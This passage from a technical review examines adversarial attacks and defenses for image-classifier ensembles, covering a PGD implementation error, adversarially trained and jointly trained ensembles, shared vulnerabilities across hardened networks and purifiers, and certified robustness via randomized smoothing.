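Fort (2025) described the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each round of PGD stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel value of 60 could therefore rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 by the twentieth. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four. He found the problem shortly before NeurIPS in December 2024, where a workshop had accepted his paper with Lakshminarayanan, and the attack's developers acknowledged it within days. They later corrected their own paper and retitled it *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

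Fort also ran his own attack within the proper budget, on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is not directly comparable with 14%, because the model and the attack were both different. If the true figure is near 20%, it is less than half of what the original paper claimed.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the picture showed. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had.

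This can certainly happen on blurry 32×32 photographs, but two examples can't show how often. It can't explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard correctly classified 73.7% of attacked images at the same budget, so most attacked images must still contain enough information to identify the original class.

### Where the remaining robustness came from

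Nobody has attacked the parts of this defense separately with a strong adaptive attack, so the source of the last 11% to 14% is uncertain. The most useful evidence comes from a master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, in which Jabary (2025) tested the released code with and without three training options: random noise and shifts, shuffling of the four resolutions, and a little adversarial training with FGSM. The original paper does not mention the shuffling.

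Combining all three consistently gave the best results, while shuffling alone made the network less robust. PGD attacks on the final or intermediate layers could bring accuracy close to zero without them, but reduced it only slightly with them. The layer ensemble usually did better than the last layer alone, but Jabary concluded that it could not reach the best published robustness without adversarial training.

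In the more detailed experiments, Jabary switched all three options on or off together, so the results don't show the separate effect of adversarial training. Attacks on the whole ensemble were also generally ineffective, which Jabary takes as evidence that the defense works. Given KellerJordan's test, gradient masking is at least as likely an explanation as robustness.

The remaining robustness therefore more likely comes from the training and the noisy multi-resolution input than from the vote among layers. A tester could check this by running the corrected attack on the network's last layer alone. If that layer also kept 11% to 14%, the other members would have added nothing.

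## Members that are each hardened against attack

Most of the ensembles described so far lost nearly all their accuracy to a joint attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. One remedy is to make each member hard to fool before combining them, usually by adversarial training. Ensembles built this way keep about 40% to 53% accuracy at that budget under strong attacks. Most of that accuracy comes from the adversarial training, and a single hardened network of the same total size is nearly as accurate under these attacks. Hardening may also make the networks more alike, which would limit the benefit of combining them.

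### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on clean images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, lowers its loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

minimize over θ the average of max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training approximates it by running a few steps of PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then adjusting the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. Unlike certified training, this gives no guarantee against perturbations that PGD missed.

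With ten PGD steps, a training update under this method takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The method also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the hardened CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found that the hardened ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

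Single hardened networks have improved a lot. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2017 to 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 by training on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked images is also about 90%, because AutoAttack alters some images so much that the original label no longer fits. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored 75.28%.

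Two papers from late 2026 give slightly higher figures for single systems. *DIGN* reports 76.11% after adding noise and filtering to hardened networks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% for a randomized network without adversarial training. Both figures come from AutoAttack, under which Fort and Lakshminarayanan's randomized defense had also scored well before an adaptive attack removed most of its apparent robustness.

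### Two members against one larger network

The best single networks are far larger than the members of most experimental ensembles, so a fair test has to hold total size constant. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) did this on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and three training runs per design. It compared a hardened network, a hardened wider network with about twice as many parameters, and two kinds of hardened two-member ensemble that averaged probabilities. In one kind, each member trained on attacks against itself, while in the other, the members trained together on attacks against their average.

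| Hardened model | Relative size | Accuracy after 500 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 44% |
| One wider network | 2 | 47% |
| Two members trained separately | 2 | 47% |
| Two members trained jointly | 2 | 52% |

A pair without adversarial training kept 2%. Combining two separately hardened networks therefore gained no more than making one network wider, while joint training added another 5 points. The separately and jointly trained pairs had the same structure and size, so the 5-point difference comes from training against the attack the ensemble would later face.

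Adding more members helped little. With four jointly trained members, accuracy after 20 steps of PGD was 52–53%, about the same as with two. In the DVERGE study, ensembles with plain adversarial training were also no more robust with eight members than with three.

These tests predate AutoAttack, but Grefenstette and colleagues checked that the softmax was not hiding gradients. They attacked the raw scores of the four-member ensemble and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at 49.7%. When they combined logits instead of probabilities, which removes the softmax from the defense, accuracy was 48.7%. MORA later found almost no adversarial examples on hardened DVERGE ensembles that AutoAttack had missed, so standard attacks seem to work reasonably well on hardened members.

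#### Weak members in a stronger ensemble

Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked each of the four members by itself.

| | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| All four, averaged | 87.6% | 49.7% |

Joint training only requires the members' average output to be right, so it produced members that were poor classifiers on their own. The ensemble was 6 points more robust than a single network hardened by itself, but its best member was only about as robust as that network. The gain must therefore come from how the members complement each other. The researchers suggest that each member is more confident on images where it resists attack, and so outweighs the others there, but they did not test this.

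This is the best evidence for hardened ensembles, though the effect is different from low transfer. The members learned to compensate for one another's errors under a joint attack because their training included one.

### iGAT: why averaging might help hardened networks

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) offers a theory of why hardened networks benefit from averaging. Adversarial training makes a network's output change slowly as the image changes. This helps against small perturbations, but when two similar images belong to different classes, a network that confidently recognizes one tends to give the other the same label. Deng and Mu call two such images an ambiguous pair.

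Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog form an ambiguous pair, and two networks give "cat" these probabilities:

| Probability of "cat" | Cat photograph | Dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 70% | 55% |
| Network 2 | 45% | 30% |
| Average | 57.5% | 42.5% |

Each network gets one photograph wrong, but the average gets both right because each network is less confident when it is wrong. If both networks had favored "cat", averaging would not have helped. Deng and Mu prove that an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than a single network. The main condition is that, in at least 42.5% of cases, a network is confidently right about one image of the pair and only mildly wrong about the other.

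The theorem covers only fully connected networks with bounded curvature, and it compares two networks with a single network of the same kind, not with one twice the size. It also counts errors on a fixed set of images, so it doesn't rule out that an attacker who knows both networks could find a perturbation that makes both confidently wrong.

The training method based on this theory, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), starts from an existing ensemble and attacks it as a whole. It then trains one member further on each perturbed image, most often the member that assigns the true label the highest probability. With eight members, the top-ranked one receives the image about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. When the ensemble is wrong, an extra penalty lowers the highest probability that any member assigns to a wrong label.

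Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20 members, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ADP ensemble rose from 35.53% to 40.36%, the highest result in the study. The original ADP had 0% accuracy at a third of this perturbation size, so this version must already have included adversarial training. DVERGE gained 0.3 points, and the other two ensembles gained 0.1 and 1.8. The paper's improvement of "up to 17%" is relative and refers to ADP's rise from 39.63% to 46.27% under PGD.

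Specialization seems to help, as it did for the jointly trained wide ResNets. The ADP ensemble's accuracy under PGD fell from 46.3% to 42.6% when iGAT assigned images to members at random, and to 41.3% when it assigned them to the members that did worst on them.

The combining rule mattered even more. The best iGAT ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 40.36% to 29.83% when the ensemble used the highest probability any member gave each class instead of the average. A single overconfident member can decide the answer when the ensemble uses the highest probability.

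Deng and Mu did not test an ensemble with adversarial training alone. In the DVERGE study, eight ResNet-20s trained that way kept 48.9% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD at nearly the same perturbation limit, slightly more than iGAT's best result against 20 steps. Their accuracy on clean images was 79%, compared with 85% for iGAT. iGAT may therefore have improved clean accuracy more than robustness.

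### Training on images that divide the other members

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which gives an attacked image more weight in training one member when the other members disagree about it. This is because, in a three-member ensemble, member a will often decide the answer if members b and c disagree.

CEAT attacks the whole ensemble to produce an image x̃, then trains member a on

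L = CE( fₐ(x̃), y ) + μ · e^(μ·|h_b(x̃) − h_c(x̃)|) · ‖fₐ(x̃) − fₐ(x)‖² + a similar term for clean images

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that members b and c give to the true label. The second term penalizes member a for changing its output under attack. With μ = 5, the exponential factor is 1 when b and c agree and about 55 when one gives the true label 90% and the other 10%.

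An ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained with CEAT had 85.74% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.75% under AutoAttack. The best earlier ensemble method had 47.71% in the same attack test. Using three different ResNet depths, or adding a fourth ResNet-20, raised CEAT's accuracy under attack to about 53%.

The weighting by disagreement accounts for little of this. Li and colleagues removed parts of the loss and measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD:

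| Training loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint adversarial training only | 56.36% |
| Penalty added, same weight for every image | 59.74% |
| Penalty weighted by disagreement | 60.48% |

Joint adversarial training alone scored higher than the best earlier method, which reached 51.44% under the same attack. The penalty on unstable outputs added 3.4 points, and weighting it by the other members' disagreement added 0.7. The 3.4 points may overstate the improvement, because as Li and colleagues increased μ, accuracy rose under PGD but fell slightly under AutoAttack. Part of the gain under PGD may therefore come from making PGD less effective.

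They did not compare the ensemble with one network that uses the same amount of compute. The 75% that the best single networks reach isn't a suitable comparison, because three ResNet-20s have under a million parameters in total, while the smallest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 6 million.

### What diversity adds to hardened members

Across these studies, adversarial training raises robust accuracy from almost zero to roughly 45%, and everything else changes it by a few points. Joint training gave the largest extra gain at a fixed size, about 5 points. Explicit diversity terms helped less, and DVERGE's term made hardened ensembles less robust.

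In theory, diversity could help much more. Hsu and colleagues prove that if members fail independently under an attack, the chance that a majority vote fails shrinks exponentially as members are added. For example, an attack that fools each member 30% of the time would defeat a vote of three 22% of the time and a vote of eleven only 8% of the time. Like their theorem on transfer, this result covers only a perturbation made for one model. A joint attack would break the assumption of independence, more easily if hardening made the members' weaknesses more alike.

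### Whether hardening makes networks more alike

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, examines this possibility for hardened classifiers and for defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. Hanrui Wang and colleagues measured which parts of an image each defense remained sensitive to, and whether a perturbation made to fool one defense also fooled others.

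#### Sensitivity maps

A classifier's map labels each color value in the image 0 if the loss gradient there is tiny, and otherwise +1 or −1 to match the gradient's sign. The similarity of two classifiers is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. If four values have the labels (1, 0, −1, 1) for one network and (1, 1, −1, 0) for another, the cosine is 0.67. The researchers preferred this measure to ordinary gradient correlation because hardened networks have gradients close to zero at most pixels, and the researchers wanted to compare only the places an attacker could use.

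The classifiers were a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. Similarity was consistently positive when both networks were hardened and near zero otherwise. Because the labels include the gradient's sign, the hardened networks must partly agree on which pixels matter and which way to move them. PGD uses only the sign, so agreement on direction should help an attacker.

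#### Transfer between hardened classifiers

In the deliberately strict transfer tests, the attacker had one source model and could not query the target. The researchers used 500 images that every system classified correctly before the attack, and their main budget was 4/255. They argue that the common budget of 16/255 damages images enough to cause errors even in models that share no particular weakness. *Defense That Attacks* had used 16/255 and found that hardened networks kept only 13% accuracy against perturbations made for other hardened networks, compared with 48% against those made for ordinary ones.

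The table shows how often ten steps of PGD fooled each hardened network at 4/255. The diagonal holds direct attacks.

| Perturbation made for | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools ConvNeXt-B | Fools ViT-B | Fools Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

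Transfer between hardened classifiers was still rare in absolute terms, averaging 5.8%, compared with 2.8% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the other ordinary networks. The researchers emphasize a relative measure, which divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. By that measure, transferred attacks on hardened networks were 10% to 32% as successful as direct ones. The figure is only a few percent for the ordinary networks, which a direct attack normally fools almost every time.

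Part of this increase could occur because the networks are vulnerable on the same images. After hardening, the images that remain vulnerable are mostly those close to a decision boundary, and these may be the same for every network. The success rate of transferred perturbations could then rise relative to that of direct attacks, even if the networks' gradients were no better aligned.

The overlap was much larger among three hardened image encoders for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Perturbations made for one encoder were 43% to 91% as successful against another as direct attacks on that other encoder. But all three encoders have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained model, CLIP, so shared starting weights could explain much of the overlap, as they might in SHIELD.

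#### Purification defenses

A purification defense tries to remove any perturbation from an image before passing the image to a classifier. SHIELD's JPEG compression is a simple example. Diffusion purifiers, a newer kind, add noise to the image and then use an image generator to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found early tests had overestimated the robustness of these purifiers. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack overestimates their robustness because the purifiers obscure gradients, and PGD averaged over their randomness is a stronger test.

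*Shared Vulnerabilities* tests eight purifiers, placed in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, against adversarial images made using a ninth, a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM. The attack ran 40 steps of PGD through DDIM, averaging gradients over five random draws, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

| Purifier | Fooled by PGD on the bare classifier | Fooled by PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|
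| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The paper gives the average transfer success as 80.4%, but that figure includes the classifier with no purifier, which the attack fooled 87.6% of the time. The average for the eight purifiers is 79.5%.

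An attacker could therefore do well against an ensemble of these purifiers even without a joint attack. Each perturbed image fooled 6.4 of the eight on average, so at least 59% of the images must have fooled five or more. Choosing a purifier at random would not help much, since even the most resistant one failed on 58% of the images.

Transfer depended heavily on which purifier the perturbations were made through. Those made through the mean filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Strong purifiers remove most perturbations that work against weak ones, but perturbations that survive a strong purifier usually survive a weak one too. This resembles the pattern between SHIELD's members, where perturbations made at light compression often failed under heavy compression, more than it resembles a weakness shared equally by the whole family.

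All the purifiers also protected the same classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The low transfer from the mean filter shows that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer, but the study doesn't show how far transfer would fall if each purifier protected a different classifier.

The purifiers' sensitivity maps are weaker evidence than the attacks. Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so the researchers added random noise to the image and labeled each location by how the purifier's output responded. A +1 label means that the output remains sensitive to the noise, without indicating direction. Two unrelated maps can look similar just because both contain many +1 labels. If each had +1 at a random 70% of locations and 0 elsewhere, their expected cosine similarity would be about 0.7.

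*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) also found JPEG compression to be weak protection in a white-box test on AI agents that view web-shop pages. When the attack accounted for the compression, accuracy on 60 pages fell from 40.0% to 8.3%.

#### Evidence that hardened networks still differ

Other studies disagree about how far hardening makes networks alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks of different architectures were unaffected by many of the same changes to an image. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which measures similarity by how well attacks transfer, gave five ResNet-18s hardened by different methods a score of 3.15, compared with 3.27 for ordinary ResNet-50s trained by different methods. The hardened group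 was, if anything, slightly less alike, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different datasets.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, altered images until they contained the features that one network relied on for a chosen picture, then checked whether other networks gave them the same label. Agreement rose with the strength of adversarial training, so the more strongly trained networks used more similar features. On ordinary photographs, however, agreement among the same networks fell. Two hardened members can therefore disagree often on clean images and still depend on features that one perturbation could change for both. Disagreement on clean images, which some diversity methods encourage, is weak evidence that a joint attack will fail.

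#### The trade-off for an ensemble

None of the *Shared Vulnerabilities* experiments attacked an ensemble jointly, so they can't show how much the similarity between members reduces robustness. Direct attacks fooled ViT-B on 42.0% of the images and Swin-B on 32.4%. If this short PGD attack found every vulnerable image, one perturbation could fool both models on at most 32.4%. The true share might be close to that limit or far below it, and the transfer rates of 5.4% and 13.6% aren't enough to determine which.

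The linear model from earlier suggests that hardening is still worthwhile. Suppose it doubles the perturbation needed to fool each member, from m to 2m, but raises the correlation between members' gradients from 0 to 0.5. Fooling four hardened members would take a perturbation of about 2.5m, compared with 2m for four ordinary members with perpendicular gradients. But a single hardened network already takes 2m, so the other three increase the required perturbation by only about a quarter. Going from three hardened members to eight would increase it by 9%, which fits the nearly flat results for larger hardened ensembles.

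## Ensembles with a proved guarantee

Every robust accuracy reported so far, including the 40% to 53% of the hardened ensembles, is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. A certified defense has a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of an image changes the answer. The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and covers joint attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

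The easiest way to certify an ensemble is to certify its members one at a time. Jonas and Evans point out that under a unanimity rule one robust member is enough, because the attacker has to fool every member. Under a majority vote, more than half the members must be robust. Neither test accounts for members having different weaknesses, so both can greatly underestimate the ensemble's robustness. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) instead uses the members' combined margin and weights the members to raise a provable lower bound on it. When five members had the same design, the best weights were all close to one fifth, which is nearly plain averaging.

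Methods that analyze a network's internal calculations work only for fairly small networks. In 2019, none of them could certify a network large enough for ImageNet.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds for a classifier of any size or design. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value of each copy, classifies them, and outputs the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy.

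Suppose p is 90%. Moving the original image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the 10% of copies with other answers all lie on the side the attacker is moving toward, behind a flat boundary. For a Gaussian cloud, a boundary that cuts off 10% lies 1.28s from the center. The attacker must move the center past this boundary before the other answers become the majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse, so after any perturbation δ the original answer still has a probability of at least

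Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / s )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 90% and 1.16 for p = 99%.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or how the attacker found δ, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight, the noise level and the combining rule. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. Older proofs gave smaller radii, and *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defenses, still describes this type of certificate as the best performing.

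Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only about 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8s.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, even for a network trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack was 67% at s = 0.25 and 44% at s = 1. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least r, was 49% at r = 0.5, 37% at r = 1 and 12% at r = 3. A perturbation of length 1 can shift one pixel value across its full range, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each.

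### Why averaging members enlarges the radius

An ensemble can replace the single classifier. All the members process each noisy copy, and the ensemble's answer for that copy is the class with the highest average logit. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains why this raises p.

Let zₖ be member k's margin on a noisy copy, the true label's logit minus that of a wrong label. Suppose each of K margins has variance σ², and any two have correlation ζ. The variance of their sum contains K variances and K(K−1) covariances of ζσ² each. Averaging divides the sum by K and its variance by K²:

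Var(z̄) = ( Kσ² + K(K−1)ζσ² ) / K² = σ² · (1 + (K−1)ζ) / K

With ten members and ζ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², compared with 0.1σ² if the members were independent. As K grows, the variance approaches ζσ², and adding members cannot reduce it below that.

Averaging leaves the mean margin unchanged, so a smaller variance means that fewer noisy copies have a negative margin. Suppose there are two classes, the margins are normally distributed, and the mean margin and σ are both 1. One member is right on 84% of the copies, which gives a radius of s. Ten members with ζ = 0.5 are right on 91%, which gives a radius of 1.35s. Adding more members with the same ζ cannot raise the radius above 1.41s. For linear members, the radius equals the distance that a joint attack needs in the linear model described earlier, with ζ as the gradient correlation.

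If the mean margin is negative, a smaller variance makes the ensemble more consistently wrong.

#### How correlated the members were

The margins vary because networks trained from different random seeds give different scores to the same clean image, and because each network's scores change with the noise. Horváth and colleagues estimated the correlation between networks separately for each source of variation, using up to 50 ResNet-20 networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The correlation was about 0 for the differences between training runs and about 0.82 for the responses to noise.

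Averaging therefore removes most of the variation between training runs, but at most 18% of the variance that the noise causes. If the networks respond roughly linearly to small noise, 0.82 is also an estimate of their gradient correlation. In the linear model, even an unlimited number of members would then increase the perturbation needed for a joint attack by only about 10%.

#### Measured gains

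The next table compares one ResNet-110 with an ensemble that averages ten of them on CIFAR-10, at s = 0.5. Gaussian training uses noisy images, Consistency training also penalizes answers that vary with the noise, and SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training. Each cell gives the result for the single network, then for the ensemble.

| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy, r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
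|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 / 0.648 | 42.2% / 49.8% | 22.0% / 29.8% | 10.8% / 15.0% |
| Consistency | 0.708 / 0.756 | 48.8% / 49.4% | 36.0% / 38.6% | 22.4% / 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 / 0.730 | 46.0% / 45.8% | 37.2% / 38.8% | 28.0% / 30.4% |

The average radius rose by 21% with the simplest training but by only 3% with SmoothAdv. At s = 1 the SmoothAdv gain was about 1%, so the range of "5% to 21%" in Horváth and colleagues' summary leaves out the smallest gains. These figures come from 500 test images, and differences of a point or so may be due to chance. On ImageNet, ensembling three Consistency networks raised certified accuracy at r = 2 from 24.4% to 28.6%.

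Small ensembles achieved most of the improvement, as the variance formula predicts. With Gaussian training at s = 0.25, the average radius was 0.434 for one ResNet-20, 0.500 for five and 0.517 for fifty. Three ResNet-20s also did better than one ResNet-110 with twice their total number of parameters. This was easy to achieve because a single ResNet-110 did little better than a single ResNet-20.

More noisy copies are not a good substitute for more members. Testing a single network on a million copies takes the same computation as testing ten networks on 100,000 copies each, but with Gaussian training the single network had an average radius of 0.552 and the ensemble 0.648. With Consistency training the two were almost equal, at 0.752 and 0.756, because the extra copies let the single network certify some radii larger than the ensemble could with 100,000 copies.

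Horváth and colleagues also combined three networks, each trained by a different method. The ensemble's average radius was 0.567, about 4% above that of its best member. They concluded that mixing methods helps less than combining networks of one kind, but they compared the three mixed networks with ten similar ones. Three Consistency-trained ResNet-20s gained only 3%, so combining mixed networks may help as much as combining similar ones when the ensembles are the same size.

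### Diverse gradients and large margins

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions that make an ensemble robust and then trained members to meet them. Yang and Li also led the work on TRS, and the theorem in this paper uses the same idea of smoothness.

For an averaging ensemble, let m̄ be the average margin between the true label and a wrong one, here measured in probabilities, and let ḡ be the average of the members' margin gradients. If the members are β-smooth, no perturbation of length up to r can change the answer provided that, for every wrong label,

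‖ḡ‖ ≤ m̄/r − βr

Conversely, the ensemble can be robust at that radius only if ‖ḡ‖ ≤ m̄/r + βr. If ‖ḡ‖ lies between the two limits, the theorem does not determine whether the ensemble is robust.

For example, let m̄ = 0.6, r = 0.5 and β = 0.2, so the limits are 1.1 and 1.3. If two members have parallel gradients of length 1.4, their average gradient also has length 1.4, which is above the upper limit, so some perturbation fools the ensemble. If the gradients are perpendicular, their average has length 0.99, which is below the lower limit, so the ensemble is provably robust even though neither member is robust alone.

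Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient. But the theorem limits the length of the average gradient relative to the margin, so short gradients would work as well as diverse ones, and a large enough margin can make up for parallel gradients. They emphasize diversity because forcing gradients to be short limits what a network can learn.

Ordinary networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to be useful, but averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise gives a smooth model with β at most 2/s². Even with this smoothing, the sufficient condition cannot certify a radius above 0.71s. Yang and colleagues therefore used the theorem to design the training and randomized smoothing to compute the certificates.

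#### Diversity-regularized training

Their method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients, and the second falls as their margins grow. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-110 members, using the best noise level for each radius.

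| Certified accuracy | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian, average of three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian with DRT, average of three | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| SmoothAdv, one network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| SmoothAdv, average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
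| SmoothAdv with DRT, average of three | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

At r = 1.5, plain averaging added about 2 points with both Gaussian and SmoothAdv training, and DRT added another 9 points with Gaussian training and 6 with SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, DRT helped only at large radii. With SmoothAdv members, it raised certified accuracy at r = 2.5 from 26.2% to 29.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 55.2% to 49.8%.

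Both penalties helped, and the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii. The gradient penalty falls when gradients get shorter as well as when they diverge, so diversity may not explain all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also adapted the ADP and GAL losses to this setting, and DRT's certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 points higher than that of either method.

### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, June 2026) uses five members and varies the noise and the labels used to train them. The standard deviation of the noise ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times a base level. The labels are class probabilities from a teacher network, and each member has a different setting for how evenly those probabilities are spread over the classes.

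CEAR has two rules for combining its members' predictions. The first is a weighted average that gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy on a validation set. The second is the geometric median, the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. A single extreme member can't move the geometric median far. But when Sadig and colleagues discuss running time, they describe the second rule as averaging log-probabilities, which doesn't give the same protection against an extreme member.

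The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results, using the best noise level for each radius and, for CEAR, the best version. SWEEN is a weighted ensemble from 2020.

| Certified accuracy | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76% | 38% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR | 79% | 51% | 25% | 15% | 8% |

CEAR beats both baselines but scores lower than Yang and colleagues' plain average of three networks at every radius. Differences in training may explain this, since Sadig and colleagues' single network is also weaker than the earlier one, at 38% instead of 47.4% for r = 0.5.

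The effect of varying the noise depended on the combining rule. Varied noise raised certified accuracy at r = 1 from 15% to 20% with the weighted average at s = 1, but lowered it from 25% to 17% with the geometric median at s = 0.5. The tables also contain at least one error. The single network's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rises from 7% at r = 0.4 to 9% at r = 0.5, which is impossible because every image certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one.

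Sadig and colleagues also attacked CEAR with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and report a success rate of 46%, compared with 96.56% for a single network. They computed each perturbation against one member and then tested it on the whole ensemble, so the 46% is a transfer rate. An attack on all the members jointly would probably succeed more often, though it could not invalidate the certificates.

### Costs and limits

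Certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image with a single network, and the time grows in proportion to the number of members. Horváth and colleagues spent 41 hours certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images with ten ResNet-110s. They reduced the time by fixing the target radius in advance, starting with 100 noisy copies and adding more only when the result was unclear. They also skipped the last five members whenever the first five agreed. Together these shortcuts made certification 10 to 67 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

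Classifying an image takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the counts were too close. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image so that two classes are nearly tied. The guarantee rules out a wrong answer within the radius, except for a small chance of sampling error, but it does not rule out a refusal.

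The guarantee also applies only to the ℓ2 norm. Other kinds of noise give certificates for other norms, and Horváth and colleagues found that averaging three members helped with those too. Most of the attacks described earlier use ℓ∞ budgets, for which certificates are usually converted from ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Horváth's and Yang's ensembles have certified accuracies of at most about 25% at r = 1.75, roughly half the accuracy that the best hardened ensembles keep under strong attacks. The certified ensembles' true accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget may be much higher, because the ℓ2 guarantee also covers many perturbations that this budget forbids.

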